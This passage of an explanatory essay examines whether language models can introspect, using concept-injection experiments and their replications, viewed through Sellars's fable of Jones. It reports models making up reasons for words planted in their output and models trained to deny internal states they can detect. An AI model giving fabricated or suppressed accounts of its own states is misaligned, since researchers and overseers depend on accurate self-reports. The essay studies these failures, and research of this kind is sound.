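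Training text alone cannot explain this result, because the prompt was the same whether or not Lindsey injected a concept. But training text could explain the details the models added. When Lindsey injected "constellations", for example, Opus 4.1 described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly. Lindsey warns that such details may be invented.

Lindsey also tested whether an injection makes a model more likely to answer yes to any question. He found no such effect on unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. He then tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because this allowed it to talk about bread. When he told the model it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18 percent.

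In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that it was an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread before that point, the model more often answered that it had meant to write the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread afterward, did not have the same effect. The answer that it had meant to write the word was false, since Lindsey had supplied it, but that answer depended on what the model's earlier activity had represented.

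### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen and Llama. Among coherent answers, Qwen detected up to 54 percent of injections at its best layer, and Llama up to 32 percent. Neither model named the right concept more than about 14 percent of the time at any layer. There were no false positives, but the researchers ran only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

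Qwen's wrong guesses had no apparent connection with the injected concepts, and 75 percent of them were "apple." Stopping the injection before Qwen began to answer had little effect on how many injections it detected, but greatly reduced how often it mentioned the right concept after injections in the later layers. The researchers concluded that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it is, and that the guess is sometimes right because the continuing injection pushes the model toward the word.

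Some of the detections may not be genuine either. At one setting, Qwen answered yes 29 percent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it said yes to either of these questions, so a general tendency to say yes probably does not explain all its claims.

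Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from an odd prompt. In some trials, they injected nothing but told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama and Qwen models often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers added "a manipulated prompt" as a possible answer, the models still could not reliably tell the two apart. The researchers concluded that the models may be responding to anything out of the ordinary. They could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey used.

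For Sellars's purposes, the models' wrong guesses about what a thought was are more damaging than their inability to tell where it came from. Dick can report that he is thinking about rain without knowing whether the clouds or a remark of Tom's prompted the thought, but he has to be able to say what he is thinking. A man who could tell only that something was on his mind, and usually guessed that it was apples, would not have learned to report his thoughts.

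The models Lindsey tested had not been trained to detect injections, so his experiment had no equivalent of Jones correcting Dick in the fable. Other researchers have since trained models to do this. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites a case in which trained models detected injections of new concepts with high accuracy and no false positives. Such training could teach a model to report its states or to respond to some side effect of the injection.

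Training can also make a model deny a state it can detect. Lederman and Mahowald found that injections made "yes" far more likely in the middle layers of models that went on to answer no. Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection* (2026), cite an experiment in which suppressing a model's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 11 to 64 percent and its false positive rate from 0 to 7 percent. In their own tests, giving a Llama model information about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75 to 38 percent, but similar information raised a Qwen model's accuracy. A model's "no" is therefore weak evidence that it lacks access to a state.

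### States that are ready for words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to find the states a language model can report. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), their method estimates how much each pattern of internal activity affects what the model later writes, averaged over many contexts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the patterns found this way to a "global workspace" in the brain, which some neuroscientists believe makes selected information available for speech and deliberate reasoning.

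If the method works, researchers could check a model's reports against its internal activity without planting anything. But selecting states by their effect on words is not enough to show that the words describe those states correctly. A state that makes a model likely to write "bread" might do nothing else, in which case it would be closer to the readiness to speak in Sellars's modified Rylean account than to the thoughts Jones posited. The Anthropic researchers argue that the states they found also take part in reasoning, which would make them better candidates for thoughts.

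### What a reliable report would establish

Suppose a model learned to name concepts planted in it correctly nearly every time, without reading its own output, and also reported concepts that became active in the ordinary way. Its statements would then have a reporting use, and researchers could rely on them as evidence about its internal activity. They could reasonably ask it what had influenced its description of a loan applicant, provided they had also tested its reports of such influences.

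Correctly reporting the concept "bread" would not show that a model has beliefs, because a concept is not a claim that could be believed. Reports of beliefs may be easier to obtain but less informative. If researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, whatever led it to write "in Rome" could also lead it to write "I believe it is in Rome", much as Gordon proposed for people. This report would depend on the edited state, but researchers would still have to find out whether that state functioned as a belief in other contexts.

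Reliable reports also would not show that the model felt anything. Jones's theory does not imply that having a thought feels like anything, and Lindsey makes no claim about whether models have experiences. Lederman and Mahowald note, however, that introspective access to a state may be enough to make it conscious on Rosenthal's theory, which explains consciousness by thoughts about one's own mental states. A defender of that theory would need evidence that the model represents its own state, not just that the state causes a report. Singh and colleagues point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its internal numbers grew too large. Its reports might be reliable, but they would not show that the program had thoughts about itself.
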